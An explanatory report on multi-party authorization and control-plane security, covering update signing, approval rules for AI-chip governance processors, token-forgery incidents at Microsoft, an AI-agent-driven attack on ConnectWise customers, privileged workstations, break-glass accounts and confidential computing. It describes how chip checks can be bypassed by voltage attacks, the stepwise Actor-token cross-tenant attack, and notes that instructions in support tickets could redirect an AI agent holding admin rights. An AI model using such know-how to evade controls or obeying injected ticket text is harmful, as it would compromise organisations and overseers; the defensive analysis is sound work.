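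The program that splits a key into shares knows the whole key. Porechna (2026), in *The Native-Signature Boundary in Post-Quantum Distributed Authorization*, counts a design as resistant to a lone signer only if no participant or component can authorize alone at any point, including during setup. Some schemes meet this standard by having the signers generate the key together. A common alternative, in which a secure machine stores the complete key and signs once enough people approve, fails because whoever captures that machine can sign without their approval.

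Joint signatures are harder to replace than separate ones. If quantum computers threaten the current signature method, the signers may need new key shares and a new protocol for signing together. With separate signatures, each signer can switch independently, but devices need software that can count the signatures.

The Update Framework, a design for software updates introduced by Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues in 2010, uses separate signatures and divides authority among four roles:

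| Role | What its signatures confirm | What a captor of its keys alone could do |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Which keys each role uses, and how many must sign | Replace the keys for every role |
| Targets | The size and digital fingerprint of each release | Prepare a malicious release, but not present it as current |
| Snapshot | Which versions of the release lists belong together | Very little without the timestamp key |
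| Timestamp | Which snapshot is the latest | Hide new releases for a time |

Suppose a security company uses a 3-of-5 rule for root and 2-of-3 for targets. It keeps those keys offline, and keeps one key each for snapshot and timestamp on its update server. A laptop looking for an update takes these steps:

1. It checks for a new root file, and accepts one only if enough of the old root keys and enough of the new ones have signed it.
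2. It checks the timestamp's signature and expiry date, and rejects any version older than the last one it saw.
3. It confirms that the snapshot matches the timestamp, and that the targets file matches the snapshot.
4. It counts the signatures on the targets file, which needs two from different keys.
5. It downloads the release and installs it only if the size and fingerprint match.

An attacker who captures the update server gets the snapshot and timestamp keys. They can keep laptops on an old version until the targets file expires, but can't make the laptops install a malicious one. The server's administrator can't appoint new signers either, because that takes three root keys. But if the attacker also controls the build system, the signers may approve a malicious release without realising it.

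### Update approval for AI chips

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, propose a similar rule for AI chips. In their design, a small processor attached to each chip checks that its owner keeps promises about how they use it, for instance in an international agreement on AI training. Since those promises will need to change, the processor has to accept updates, but only if enough of a set list of stakeholders authorize them. A minimal version of the algorithm would be:

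1. The processor stores *n* public keys, the threshold *k* and the current version number.
2. When an update arrives, it discards invalid signatures and counts each stakeholder at most once.
3. If at least *k* have signed and the version number is higher than the current one, it installs the update.
4. Otherwise, it keeps the existing rules.

Different kinds of update could require approval from different stakeholders. An update could also change the rules for accepting later updates, which would make it as sensitive as The Update Framework's root file. If three of five stakeholders can change the number of approvals required, they can lower it to one.

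For international agreements, Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, consider supermajorities as an alternative to designated approvers. They also suggest giving updates limited lifetimes, with a baseline set of rules to fall back on. Stakeholders could then restore the baseline by refusing to renew an update, so the content of the baseline rules would matter a great deal.

Someone who captures the control plane may also have physical access to the chip. Petrie and Aarne describe attacks that disturb a chip's voltage as it checks a signature, which can make it accept unauthorized software. Requiring more approvers doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can bypass the check that counts approvals. The processor therefore needs defenses against such attacks and an enclosure that reveals tampering or disables the chip in response.

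### Careless, colluding and coerced approvers

Honest signers can let an attack through by mistake. Suppose a captor controls one signer in a 2-of-3 group and needs one of the other two to approve a malicious request. If each honest signer mistakenly approves half of such requests, the captor has a 75% chance of success. In a 3-of-5 group with one captured signer, the chance is still 69%. The larger group helps much more when signers read what they sign. If they mistakenly approve only one malicious request in ten, the captor's chance is 19% in the 2-of-3 group and 5% in the 3-of-5 group.

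There is little evidence about how carefully people review updates and wipe orders, but researchers have studied code review. In *Less Is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues had 150 participants review code with security flaws. Asking them to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to find a flaw. Adding a checklist did not significantly improve on this. A captor can make a flaw harder to find than those in the experiment, and can make a wipe request look just like a routine response to a stolen laptop.

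Attackers can also show careful reviewers false information. In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, which required several people to sign transfers. The signers had separate keys, but they all reviewed transfers on the same web page, which the thieves had altered to show a different transaction from the one the signers were approving.

Collusion is less likely between parties with opposing interests. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each supply a security processor for the same chip, which would lock down if the processors' outputs didn't match. Other countries could trust the chip as long as they believed the blocs would not collude. But either bloc could disable the chip by making its processor produce a different output.

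Protecting against coercion calls for a similar separation, because a government can compel five signers in its territory as easily as one. If the five are split two, two and one among three countries, no single government can force an approval under a 3-of-5 rule or block one by silencing its own signers, but two governments working together could do both.

### Delay in emergencies

The 0.86% chance of having too few signers under a 3-of-5 rule is an average, and the risk is higher at night. If each signer had a 50% chance of being asleep at 3 a.m., both 2-of-3 and 3-of-5 rules would have too few signers half the time. Having signers in different time zones would reduce this risk. An AI system could approve requests at any hour, but several copies of one model might make the same mistake, so they shouldn't count as separate approvers.

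Intune adds further delay by not notifying approvers of new requests. Microsoft advises administrators to contact them directly when a change is urgent. Requests expire if nobody acts within three days, which is longer than the two days CISA gave agencies to deal with the PHP flaws in October. A company can also lock itself out by requiring approval for role changes before it has finished setting up its approvers. Microsoft's instructions for fixing this start with deleting the approval rule.

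Companies can reduce the delay by reserving approval for actions that are hard to reverse. Intune's rule covers wiping a laptop but not locking it, so help-desk staff can lock a stolen one immediately and wait for permission to erase it. Similarly, one engineer should be able to pause a rollout, even if restarting it requires three engineers.

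## Identity providers and signing keys shared across tenants

Three approvers with separate passwords usually log in through the same identity provider. The provider gives each approver a token, a short signed message that the approver's browser sends with every later request. Anyone who can forge the provider's signature can therefore act as any of the three.

### How a service checks a token

An identity provider signs tokens with a secret key and publishes a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't make them. Suppose an administrator at company A logs in to a shared management service and orders a laptop wiped. Before it checks whether the administrator's role allows this, the service should make five checks on the token:

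| Check | Question | What can happen if the service skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Does the signature match one of the published keys? | Anyone can write a token for any user |
| Issuer | Does that key belong to the identity system for this kind of account? | A key meant for one identity system works in another |
| Intended recipient | Did the provider issue the token for this service? | A token for the canteen's menu app works on the laptop console |
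| Tenant | Does the laptop belong to the company named in the token? | An administrator at company A can wipe company B's laptops |
| Expiry | Is the token still valid? | A token stolen once works forever |

The service can do all of this without contacting the identity provider, so people who have already logged in can keep working while the provider is down. The drawback is that the provider has no record of forged tokens or of which tokens services accept.

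If every cell and region accepts tokens signed with the same key, anyone who steals that key can enter all of them. A missing check in the code that validates tokens can also let an attacker into all of them, even if no key is stolen, because they normally all run the same code.

### The stolen 2016 key

In May and June 2023, Storm-0558, a group with ties to the Chinese government, read email at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts. Its victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and it downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, found that the group had forged authentication tokens with a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts.

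Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. Its system for business accounts changed keys automatically, but staff changed the consumer keys by hand, and infrequently. They stopped in 2021, after a manual change contributed to a major cloud outage. Staff had no automatic alert about the age of the keys in use, so services still accepted this key seven years after Microsoft made it.

A consumer key should not have opened business mailboxes, but the email service accepted valid signatures from the wrong identity system. Customers had asked for a single address where their software could find the public keys for both consumer and business accounts, and Microsoft provided one without properly updating the code that told the two apart. The flaw let the key open essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world. There were few victims because the group was selective, probably to avoid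 detection.

The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security staff had written an alert, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, that looked for unusual programs opening mailboxes. The alert depended on a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. Most other victims didn't have that licence, so Microsoft had not collected those records for them. The Commerce Department, for example, could turn the log on but couldn't see what the intruders had already read.

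Microsoft revoked the key in late June, about six weeks after the first known access. From then on, any token signed with it had to be a forgery, which helped investigators trace the group's activity. When the board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft had investigated 46 hypotheses but still didn't know how the group had obtained the key. In September 2023, it had publicly named a file saved after a system crash as the probable source, but it found no such file containing the key and took six months to correct the statement. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

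### One token for every tenant

Two years later, the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a way into other companies' tenants that required no stolen key. *One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025) describes undocumented "Actor tokens", which Microsoft's services used to act on behalf of users. When Exchange needed to act for a user, it obtained an Actor token signed by Entra and put it inside a second, unsigned token that named the user. For the next 24 hours, Exchange could name any other user in the unsigned token without going back to Entra.

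An old interface for managing Entra, the Azure AD Graph API, did not check that both tokens belonged to the same tenant. Mollema could therefore obtain an Actor token in a test tenant and use it in another. An attacker would have needed four steps:

1. Look up the victim's tenant ID, which is public.
2. Find the internal number of any user there. Microsoft assigned these numbers in sequence, so guessing one would take minutes to hours.
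3. Name that user in the unsigned token and ask for a list of Global Administrators.
4. Name one of those administrators in a new token and change anything in the tenant.

The attack could also have spread from one tenant to the next. Companies invite outsiders into their tenants as guests, and a guest account contains the person's number from their home tenant. An attacker could read those numbers, impersonate the guests in their home tenants and look for more guests there. If each tenant led to five new ones, the eighth round alone would reach about 390,000 tenants. Mollema estimated that an attacker could, within minutes, collect enough information to enter most of the world's tenants, but he tried only the individual steps, in test tenants.

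Stricter login rules would not have protected customers, because Actor tokens bypassed them. Reading the directory left no trace in the victim's logs. The logs usually recorded changes, but the entries appeared to come from a real administrator, except that they showed a Microsoft product's name in place of the person's.

Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-55241, three days after Mollema reported it. The company found no sign in its internal records that anyone had exploited it. Customers can do little to confirm this, because an attacker who only read data would have left no trace for them to examine. The flaw probably did not extend from the public cloud to Microsoft's national clouds, which have their own signing keys, though Mollema had no access to those clouds to test this.

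### The ConnectWise attack

In October 2026, attackers used genuine tokens to enter the tenants of ConnectWise customers. ConnectWise sells software to companies that run other businesses' IT. Its Cloud Backup service copies and restores customers' Microsoft 365 data, so it has permission to read and write mailboxes and files. Cloud Backup is a multi-tenant application, which means ConnectWise holds the application's login credential and each customer grants the application access to its own tenant. Decipher's *Ongoing Microsoft 365 Campaign Abuses ConnectWise App* (2026) reports that attackers obtained a credential inside ConnectWise's infrastructure. They could then log in as the application wherever customers had approved it, without needing a password or a second login step.

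Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the attack to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state. ARTEX is an open-source system in which AI agents carry out an intrusion from the first scan to data theft, with little human help.

Reports of the attack use different counts. *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Microsoft did not disclose how many customers the attackers had compromised. Microsoft said the group had "reached" more than 2,250 tenants, which *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* (Tom's Hardware) describes as attempted sign-ins. *Your backup tool can read every mailbox. This week someone else did* (Heaton, 2026) summarises the lower figures that the security firm Huntress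 published for what it could see.

| What investigators counted | Number | Did the attackers get in? |
|---|---|---|
| Password guesses against 327 accounts at eight organisations, 10–14 October | More than 151,000 | No |
| Tenants where they tried to sign in as a ConnectWise application | More than 2,250 | In some cases |
| Tenants where Huntress saw sign-in activity from the attackers' address | Almost 1,000 | Not confirmed in all |
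| Tenants where Huntress had confirmed unauthorised sign-ins | 162, later 173 | Yes, though they may not have read any data |
| Tenants where they changed accounts, roles or credentials | "Multiple" | Yes |

How fast the attackers used the stolen credential is also uncertain. Microsoft gave a rate of 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute for the ConnectWise attack, and at that rate the attackers could have tried all 2,250 tenants in 47 seconds. But Kapko gives the same number as the peak rate of failed password guesses in the days before. The sign-ins that Huntress traced were a few seconds apart, over 2 hours and 21 minutes on 15 October. Trying 2,250 tenants in that time would take one attempt every 3.8 seconds, so the slower pace seems more likely for the stolen credential. Even at that pace, a person couldn't investigate each sign-in before the next.

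In one tenant, a second ConnectWise application gave itself the Global Administrator role and then added new credentials to two other trusted applications. IntelFusions' *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach* (2026) warns that such credentials keep working after ConnectWise secures its own, so each customer has to find and remove them.

Microsoft also said that in multiple instances, Storm-0940 went from first targeting an organisation to holding privileged access in less than three hours. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports that most of the group's targeting failed. The three-hour figure describes the group's fastest successes, not the experience of a typical ConnectWise customer, in a campaign against hundreds of organisations that had been under way since September.

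AI probably made the attack faster, but the number of tenants it could reach depended on how many customers had approved the applications. Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* found evidence consistent with an AI agent, in the form of scripted tools that a human operator steered. An ordinary script could also have worked through a list of tenants. Agents may have helped more with the later steps, which differ from one tenant to another, such as finding a role to take over.

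### What each remedy leaves reachable

| Remedy | What changes | What a captor could still reach |
|---|---|---|
| A separate key for each tenant or cell | Services accept a key only for its own tenant or cell | One tenant or cell per stolen key, or all of them through the system that issues keys |
| Keys held in hardware | A device signs tokens but never releases the key | Everything the key covers, while the captor can send requests to the device |
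| Automatic rotation | A new key regularly replaces the old one | Everything the key covers, until the next change |
| A record of issued tokens | Services reject tokens that aren't in the provider's database | Whatever a genuine token allows |
| Short-lived, device-bound tokens | Tokens expire quickly and work only with a secret on the user's device | Everything, if the captor can issue new tokens |
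| Logs that customers can read | Customers can see who opened their data | Everything, until someone notices and reacts |
| Narrower permissions for applications | A backup service can't change roles, for example | All the data the application may still read, in every tenant |

The board found that each technical safeguard it recommended for tokens and keys was already in use by at least one large American provider. Oracle requires every customer to have its own keys for signing requests. Google records as many of the credentials it issues as possible so that it can recognize forged ones. On AWS, each request carries a signature that authorizes only that action, so there is no general-purpose token to steal.

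Separate keys would have limited Storm-0558 to one customer for each key it stole. They would not necessarily have prevented the flaw that Mollema found, because a service still has to check that the key's tenant matches the tenant in the request, and the old interface skipped a similar check. It helps if all of a provider's services use the same well-tested code to check tokens, although a mistake in that code then affects every service. Microsoft used several versions, which slowed its repairs in 2023.

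Locking a signing key in hardware keeps an attacker from copying it. Storm-0558 could forge tokens on its own computers, but if the key had been locked in hardware, the group would have needed continued access to Microsoft's signing system. Defenders could have ended that access without changing the key, although tokens already signed would have worked until they expired. The board accepted that such hardware may not be practical at the scale of some services.

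Rotation limits how long a stolen key is useful. If a provider changes its key every 30 days and a thief copies it at a random moment, the thief can use it for 15 days on average. A thief who still has access to the provider's key store can copy the next key too.

Binding tokens to devices stops someone who copies a token from using it elsewhere. It does little against someone with the signing key, who can bind a forged token to their own device. Binding might still have saved time in 2023, when British investigators spent two days collecting victims' phones and other devices because they suspected the intruders had stolen tokens from those devices.

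Checking each token against a record of issued tokens would probably have stopped Storm-0558, because its forged tokens would not have been in the record. But each request then depends on a central database, so users may lose access when it fails. This check also doesn't work for outside services that rely on a cloud provider's logins.

None of these would have made much difference to someone holding ConnectWise's credential, because Entra would have kept issuing new, genuine tokens. Narrower permissions would have helped more. A customer could let a backup service read data every day but allow it to write only during a restore. It could also refuse applications that can promote themselves to administrator, or accept the backup service's sign-ins only from its usual network. IntelFusions' *Stolen ConnectWise backup credential opens 162 M365 tenants* (2026) reports that the attackers signed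 in from a commercial hosting company, while Cloud Backup's normal traffic came from a private Azure address range. A network rule would have blocked those sign-ins, but not an attacker inside ConnectWise's own systems.

Logs are useful only to customers who can interpret them. The board recommended that providers log all access to customers' business data, including access by the providers themselves, and keep the logs for at least six months at no extra charge. But it heard that few organisations had examined the log behind Big Yellow Taxi in detail, and that smaller organisations would struggle to do so.

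### Microsoft's changes since 2023

Microsoft told the board that by early July 2023 it had corrected the code that accepted consumer keys for business accounts, replaced other signing keys, and begun issuing new ones from the safer system it used for business customers. It also improved its monitoring for suspicious activity. In November 2023, it announced a company-wide programme called the Secure Future Initiative. Joyce (2024), a member of the board, credits Microsoft in *Cyber Safety Review Board* with significant effort to replace outdated technology and strengthen basic security.

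The board was less satisfied, noting that Russian intelligence had since broken into Microsoft's corporate email and some of its source code. It urged the company to consider delaying new features until security improved. It also wanted CISA to check each year which safeguards the major providers had adopted and to publish the results.

The Actor tokens, an important part of the old technology, were still in use in 2025. They had almost none of the safeguards that the board had recommended, since they lasted a day, couldn't be revoked and left no record when Entra issued them. Microsoft said in July 2025 that it was removing such practices, but Mollema criticised it for not disclosing how many services still used the tokens. The quick repair suggests that Microsoft had become good at responding to reports, but it reveals little about how many similar flaws remain.

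### What the remedies cost

Old services can break when a provider tightens its checks. Some Microsoft products used Actor tokens for ordinary work, such as creating a group of users, so blocking the tokens everywhere would have stopped that work. Microsoft instead blocked outsiders from obtaining Actor tokens for the old interface and let its internal services keep using them. An attacker who captures one of those services may still be able to use the tokens.

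Changing a key safely takes several steps:

1. The provider creates a new key and publishes its public half alongside the old one.
2. It waits until every service has fetched the new public key.
3. It starts signing tokens with the new key.
4. It waits until the last token signed with the old key has expired.
5. It removes the old public key from every service.

If the provider skips the second step, services reject genuine tokens and people can't log in. The last step is easy to neglect because skipping it causes no visible trouble. By 2023, Microsoft's 2016 key was no longer supposed to sign new tokens, but services still trusted it.

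Giving each tenant its own signing key makes replacing keys more work but limits the damage from a mistake. A provider with 100,000 tenants that replaces each tenant's key monthly makes about 139 replacements an hour, so it has to automate them. If one replacement in 10,000 fails, ten tenants a month lose access. With a single shared key, failures would be far rarer, but each could lock out all 100,000 tenants. Separate keys also let the provider start with a few tenants and stop if logins begin to fail.

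In an emergency, there may be no time for an orderly change. ConnectWise suspended Cloud Backup on 17 October and had it fully running again on 28 October (Kovar, 2026, *ConnectWise CTO*). The companies that manage customers' IT had to reapprove the application in every tenant, at 5 to 10 minutes per tenant (Burke, 2026, *ConnectWise Aims To Get Cloud BackUp For Microsoft 365 Up And Running*). For a company with 200 customers, that is about 17 to 33 hours of work.

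## Isolated management planes, privileged workstations and break-glass accounts

An intruder who can't steal a provider's signing key can go after an administrator's laptop instead. Suppose twelve people can log in to the console that manages 10,000 laptops. If malware infects any of their machines, the intruder can wait for that person to log in, then use the console in their name, however well the company has protected the console.

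Under the clean source principle in Microsoft's *Success criteria for privileged access strategy*, anything that controls a system must be at least as trustworthy as the system. The principle is hard to follow because control relationships form chains. If a management console also manages its administrators' laptops, a help-desk worker who can run scripts on those laptops can take over an administrator's session and so, in effect, control the console. Large companies have thousands of such relationships, some of them circular, and attackers often use automated tools to find a path through them.

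### A separate route for administrators

The usual remedy is to give administrators a route to the console that they use for nothing else. The network, accounts and machines on this route make up an isolated management plane. An administrator who wants to wipe a stolen laptop might go through these steps:

1. She puts aside her everyday laptop and opens a privileged access workstation, a locked-down machine that runs a few approved programs and has no email.
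2. The workstation connects to an administrative network that the company's other machines can't reach.
3. She logs in with a separate account, kept in a separate identity system, and confirms the login with a physical key.
4. She requests the right to wipe devices for one hour, and a colleague approves.
5. A gateway records the session and sends the recording to a server that she can't edit.
6. After an hour, the right expires.

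A privileged workstation protects against the most common way in, which is tricking a person. In its specification *Privileged Access Workstations* (2026), the European telecommunications standards body ETSI expects these workstations to make phishing much less likely to reach administrative functions. Microsoft, based on incidents it has investigated, rejects some vendors' claim that a gateway granting temporary rights makes up for an insecure laptop. Malware on the laptop can use those rights as soon as the administrator receives them.

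Temporary administrator rights help against someone who has stolen only a password. If twelve administrators have permanent rights, their accounts are open to misuse for a combined 2,016 hours a week. If each administrator activates the rights for two hours a week, the total falls to 24.

The separate identity system is often the hardest part to arrange. Intune accepts only accounts from Entra, for example, so a company can give its Intune administrators separate accounts but not a separate identity provider.

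The recording goes to a separate server because, as ETSI warns, intruders with administrative access can often subvert logs.

This design might have stopped the attack on Stryker if the attackers had only an administrator's stolen credentials, because the console would have rejected a login from any machine other than a privileged workstation. It would do much less against a dishonest administrator, who already has the workstation and the key.

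### Tiers of administrators

Most organisations can't give everyone with special permissions this treatment, so they sort these users into tiers. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and pensions, uses four tiers, based on government guidance. The table draws on DWP's *Privileged User Access Security Standard* (2026) and *Privileged Users Security Policy*.

| Tier | Example | What capture would mean |
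|---|---|---|
| 0 | The root account of a cloud service | Control of the whole organisation |
| 1 | Administrators of a critical database that several systems rely on | Widespread disruption |
| 2 | Administrators of one business application | Damage to a few components |
| 3 | Help-desk staff who reset passwords | Embarrassment, but no catastrophe |

In a tiered system, an account should never log in to a machine in a less trusted tier. If a Tier 0 administrator logs in to a Tier 2 web server to fix a fault, anyone who controls that server may be able to copy the administrator's credentials from its memory and use them at Tier 0. The administrator should use a separate Tier 2 account for the repair.

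Organisations can easily put a team or tool in the wrong tier. A help desk that can reset a Tier 0 administrator's password belongs in Tier 0, even if its staff are junior. So does a laptop management console that can run scripts on a Tier 0 workstation. DWP reports a notable increase in attackers' intent to trick support staff.

An AI agent that holds Tier 0 rights and reads customers' support tickets also breaks the rule, because a stranger could put instructions in a ticket. The risk is similar to that of an administrator opening email on a privileged workstation.

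### Adoption and workarounds

DWP now requires its own teams and its suppliers to replace permanent administrative rights with temporary ones and to confirm privileged logins on a separate device. The rules also cover access that lets someone change an AI system's training data or weights. DWP requires privileged workstations only for higher-risk work in Tiers 0 and 1. ETSI's specification, initially written for telecoms companies, also gives priority to high-risk access. These documents are evidence of what large organisations now expect, but not of how many comply, and DWP has a formal process for granting exceptions.

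The main drawback is probably lost staff time. If twelve administrators each switch to the workstation ten times a day and lose five minutes each time, the company loses ten hours of work a day. People under pressure look for ways to avoid the delay, such as forwarding a file through a personal account or leaving a session open all afternoon. ETSI warns that a poorly fitting design leads to "workarounds or shadow IT", meaning systems that staff set up without approval, and requires designers to consult the people who will use the workstations instead of assuming how they work. Microsoft also warns that overly strict security drives users outside the protected routes.

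### How Facebook locked itself out

Isolation can also lock out legitimate administrators. On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about seven hours. According to Facebook (2021), a routine maintenance command meant to assess the capacity of its backbone, the private network joining its data centres, disconnected the entire backbone instead. A tool that checks such commands should have blocked this one, but a bug let it through.

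A safety feature then made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers translate names like facebook.com into internet addresses. They stop advertising their location when they can't reach the data centres, because that usually means their own connection is faulty. With the backbone down, they all stopped advertising, so nobody could find them even though they still worked.

Many of the engineers' repair tools also needed DNS. Both the ordinary network route into the data centres and the out-of-band network, a separate route for reaching equipment when the main one fails, were down. Facebook did not explain why both failed. It sent engineers to the data centres, where strict physical security delayed them, and the routers were hard to modify even with physical access. Data Center Dynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work* adds that employees were locked out of their offices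 and unable to use a security login based on Facebook itself.

Facebook had regularly practised losing a data centre or a whole region, but never the backbone. Those drills helped engineers restart services gradually, without a surge that could have damaged electrical systems. The company still considered a slower recovery from a rare accident acceptable in return for better security every day.

### OpenAI's four hours outside

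OpenAI's engineers were locked out in a different way on 11 December 2024. The company runs its services on hundreds of clusters managed by Kubernetes, a widely used system for assigning programs to servers. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, engineers installed a new monitoring service that made every server in a cluster send resource-intensive requests to the Kubernetes control plane. Each request also took more work to process in a larger cluster, so ten times as many servers would put about a hundred times the load on the control plane. The service had caused no problems in the small test cluster.

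The control plane collapsed in most of the large clusters. Programs already running should have kept working, but they needed the control plane to look up one another's addresses. Cached addresses hid the problem for up to 20 minutes, while the rollout continued.

An alarm went off at 3:13 p.m., and engineers had identified the cause by 3:16. They only had to remove the monitoring service, but the command had to go through the control plane that the service had overloaded. They tried shrinking the clusters, blocking network access to the control plane's administrative interface, and adding capacity to it, all at the same time. The first cluster recovered 80 minutes after they found the cause, and the last one recovered at 7:38 p.m.

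An attacker could cause this kind of lock-out deliberately, possibly without an administrator's account. In OpenAI's case, the requests that overloaded the control plane came from ordinary servers, so an attacker who controlled enough of those could keep administrators out while doing something else. OpenAI had no emergency route to an overloaded control plane at the time, and promised to build one.

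### Break-glass accounts

A break-glass account is an emergency account that bypasses normal access controls when those controls fail. DWP expects teams to plan for this access at Tier 0 but use it only as a last resort.

A break-glass account that logs in through the company's usual identity provider stops working when the provider does. A separate login avoids that problem but gives the account a permanent way around second approvers, temporary rights and privileged workstations, and anyone who steals the account can use it even when there is no emergency. A company can't entirely avoid this tradeoff, but it can make the account slow to steal and impossible to use without being noticed.

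The most important decision about a break-glass credential is where to store it. A password manager that needs the normal login is useless in an emergency, so the credential should be kept offline, on a hardware key or a sheet of paper in a safe. The safe has to open without the company's network, as Facebook's experience with its offices suggests. A copy at a second site protects against fire but gives a thief another target.

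Splitting the credential among three senior engineers, any two of whom can combine their shares to recover it, reduces that risk. The engineers also need a way to contact each other that doesn't depend on the company's phones or chat service.

Alarms work unusually well on a break-glass account because nobody should use it in normal times, so every login means an emergency, a drill or stolen credentials. The alarm has to reach people through an outside service, and the account should not be able to change the alarm's settings. But a script could erase thousands of laptops before anyone responds, so the account should have only the rights needed to restore normal access. This limit is weaker than it appears, because someone who can restore an administrator's access can usually create a new administrator.

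Drills catch the ordinary ways emergency access breaks, such as an expired certificate or a departed colleague. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that something breaks it without anyone noticing. If engineers test it once a year and repair whatever they find, the account will fail in about 25% of emergencies. Testing every three months cuts that to 7%. In a good drill, engineers log in, make a harmless change and then replace the credential.

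Frequent real use of break-glass accounts is a warning sign. In *ZitPit*, a system for vetting the software that AI coding agents download, Taylor, Brousseau and colleagues (2026) argue that people will bypass a brittle control plane, so approval delays and the frequency of break-glass use are security concerns. They offer no measurements, but the argument is plausible. If staff use the emergency account every week, the normal route is too slow and they are using the emergency account for routine work.

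### Shrinking what the control plane can do

A company can also assume that someone will capture the control plane, and limit what they could do with it. An ordinary Kubernetes control plane can run any program on any server and read the passwords it stores. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes a version in which a malicious control plane could only deny service. It could stop programs or refuse to start them, but couldn't read their data or insert programs of its own.

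The design relies on confidential computing, in which a processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the host's software never holds. By default, C8s puts each pod, a small group of programs that run together, in its own confidential virtual machine. The pod then has to prove what it is through attestation, a check based on a report signed by the hardware:

1. As the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of its firmware, operating system and security settings.
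2. The pod creates a key pair inside its encrypted memory.
3. A certificate service sends the pod a random number, which prevents it from reusing an old report.
4. The processor signs a report containing the random number, the fingerprint and a digest of the pod's public key.
5. The certificate service checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker, that the fingerprint is on an approved list and that the firmware is recent enough. It then issues a certificate that lasts a few hours, and other pods refuse connections without one.
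6. If the pod needs a secret, such as the key to an AI model's encrypted weights, the certificate service forwards the report to a key store that the customer runs. The key store checks the report itself and encrypts the secret so that only that pod can read it.

A captor could start a fake pod, but its fingerprint would be wrong, so it would get neither a certificate nor a key. If the captor started a genuine pod and copied its memory, they would get only encrypted data.

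The fingerprint doesn't cover a pod's main program, which the pod downloads after it starts. C8s therefore includes a list of permitted programs, or the public key of the customer who signs them, in the settings that the fingerprint covers. Software inside the pod rejects anything else. An approved program can still do harm if someone starts it with a hostile command. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar design that addresses this by including each pod's start-up commands and settings in what the processor signs. Its servers also have a one-way "privilege fuse". Engineers install system software with full rights, then trip the fuse. From then on, the server blocks new programs that request those rights, even after a restart.

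### What C8s asks people to trust

According to Asad and colleagues, C8s still requires trust in the chip makers, the certificate service and whoever has physical access to the machines. An operator must also check the certificate service's attestation by hand when installing the service. In a public cloud, the company with physical access is usually the one whose software the design treats as hostile. Researchers have broken this kind of protection by tampering with memory hardware, in attacks such as TEE.fail and Battering RAM, and C8s does not defend against these attacks.

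Much of the control plane's old authority moves to whoever signs the list of approved programs. A captor who held both the signing key and the control plane could approve a malicious program and then run it. The list therefore needs the same protection as a Tier 0 account, and ideally several signers.

Denial of service can also be very damaging. The captor has less power over each program but can still reach all of them. Encryption doesn't stop someone with access to the storage from deleting the data. According to Asad and colleagues, losing the certificate service would only stop new pods from joining, because existing certificates keep working. But those certificates last only hours, so a captor who kept shutting the service down could halt most of the cluster within a day.

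The design also does not protect against misuse of the application itself. If Intune ran this way, an intruder who had captured Microsoft's Kubernetes control plane could not forge a wipe order, but an intruder with a customer's administrator account could still send a genuine one.

### The overhead of confidential computing

Estimates of the slowdown for AI models vary widely. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran models on the same Nvidia B200 machine with protection on and off. Well-configured systems lost about 1% to 3% of their throughput when answering requests. Standard software lost 30% to 40% in some configurations, mainly because each command to the chip takes longer over an encrypted channel. Training on eight chips slowed by 10% to 13%. The study did not measure attestation or start-up time. Asad and Grunseid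 both work for Confidential.ai, the company behind C8s.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports a larger slowdown on an older Nvidia chip. Two models produced 17.7% and 21.1% more text per second with protection off than with it on. With protection on, users also waited 21.8% and 27.8% longer for the first word. The researchers, from Mozilla's Anonym, did not trace the cause, so the gap between the two studies could come from the chips, the software or the models. They advise reserving 15% to 25% extra capacity, which means a service that needs 100 chips would rent 15 to 25 more. At the upper end of Asad and Grunseid's range for well-configured systems, it would rent about three more.

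Separate virtual machines also use memory. Asad and colleagues put this at a few hundred megabytes per pod, and starting a pod as a new cloud machine can take tens of seconds. Yang and colleagues put the memory use of an existing one-machine-per-pod system at about two gigabytes per pod, which limits a 64-gigabyte server to roughly 30 pods. Their own design saves memory by letting pods share a confidential machine, but then only software separates the pods, and a flaw in it could let a captured pod reach the others.

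## Transparency logs and reproducible builds

Attestation can prove which program a server is running, but someone still has to decide which programs to trust. Most devices rely on the publisher's signature, which shows only that someone with the signing key signed that exact file. A captor with the key could send a malicious update to fifty chosen laptops and the normal one to everyone else, and both would have valid signatures. An attacker can also tamper with the step that turns source code into a program, so the program may differ from the code that reviewers read.

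A transparency log is a public record that its operator can only add to. This makes it hard to send some people a secret version of a program. Reproducible builds let outsiders check that a program matches its source code.

### How a Merkle tree log works

Suppose a security company logs every update it releases. The log stores a hash of each one, a 32-byte fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. It arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. With eight releases, the log's software takes these steps:

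1. It computes a hash of each release.
2. It combines neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair, which gives one hash each for releases 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8.
3. It does the same again, which gives one hash for releases 1–4 and another for 5–8.
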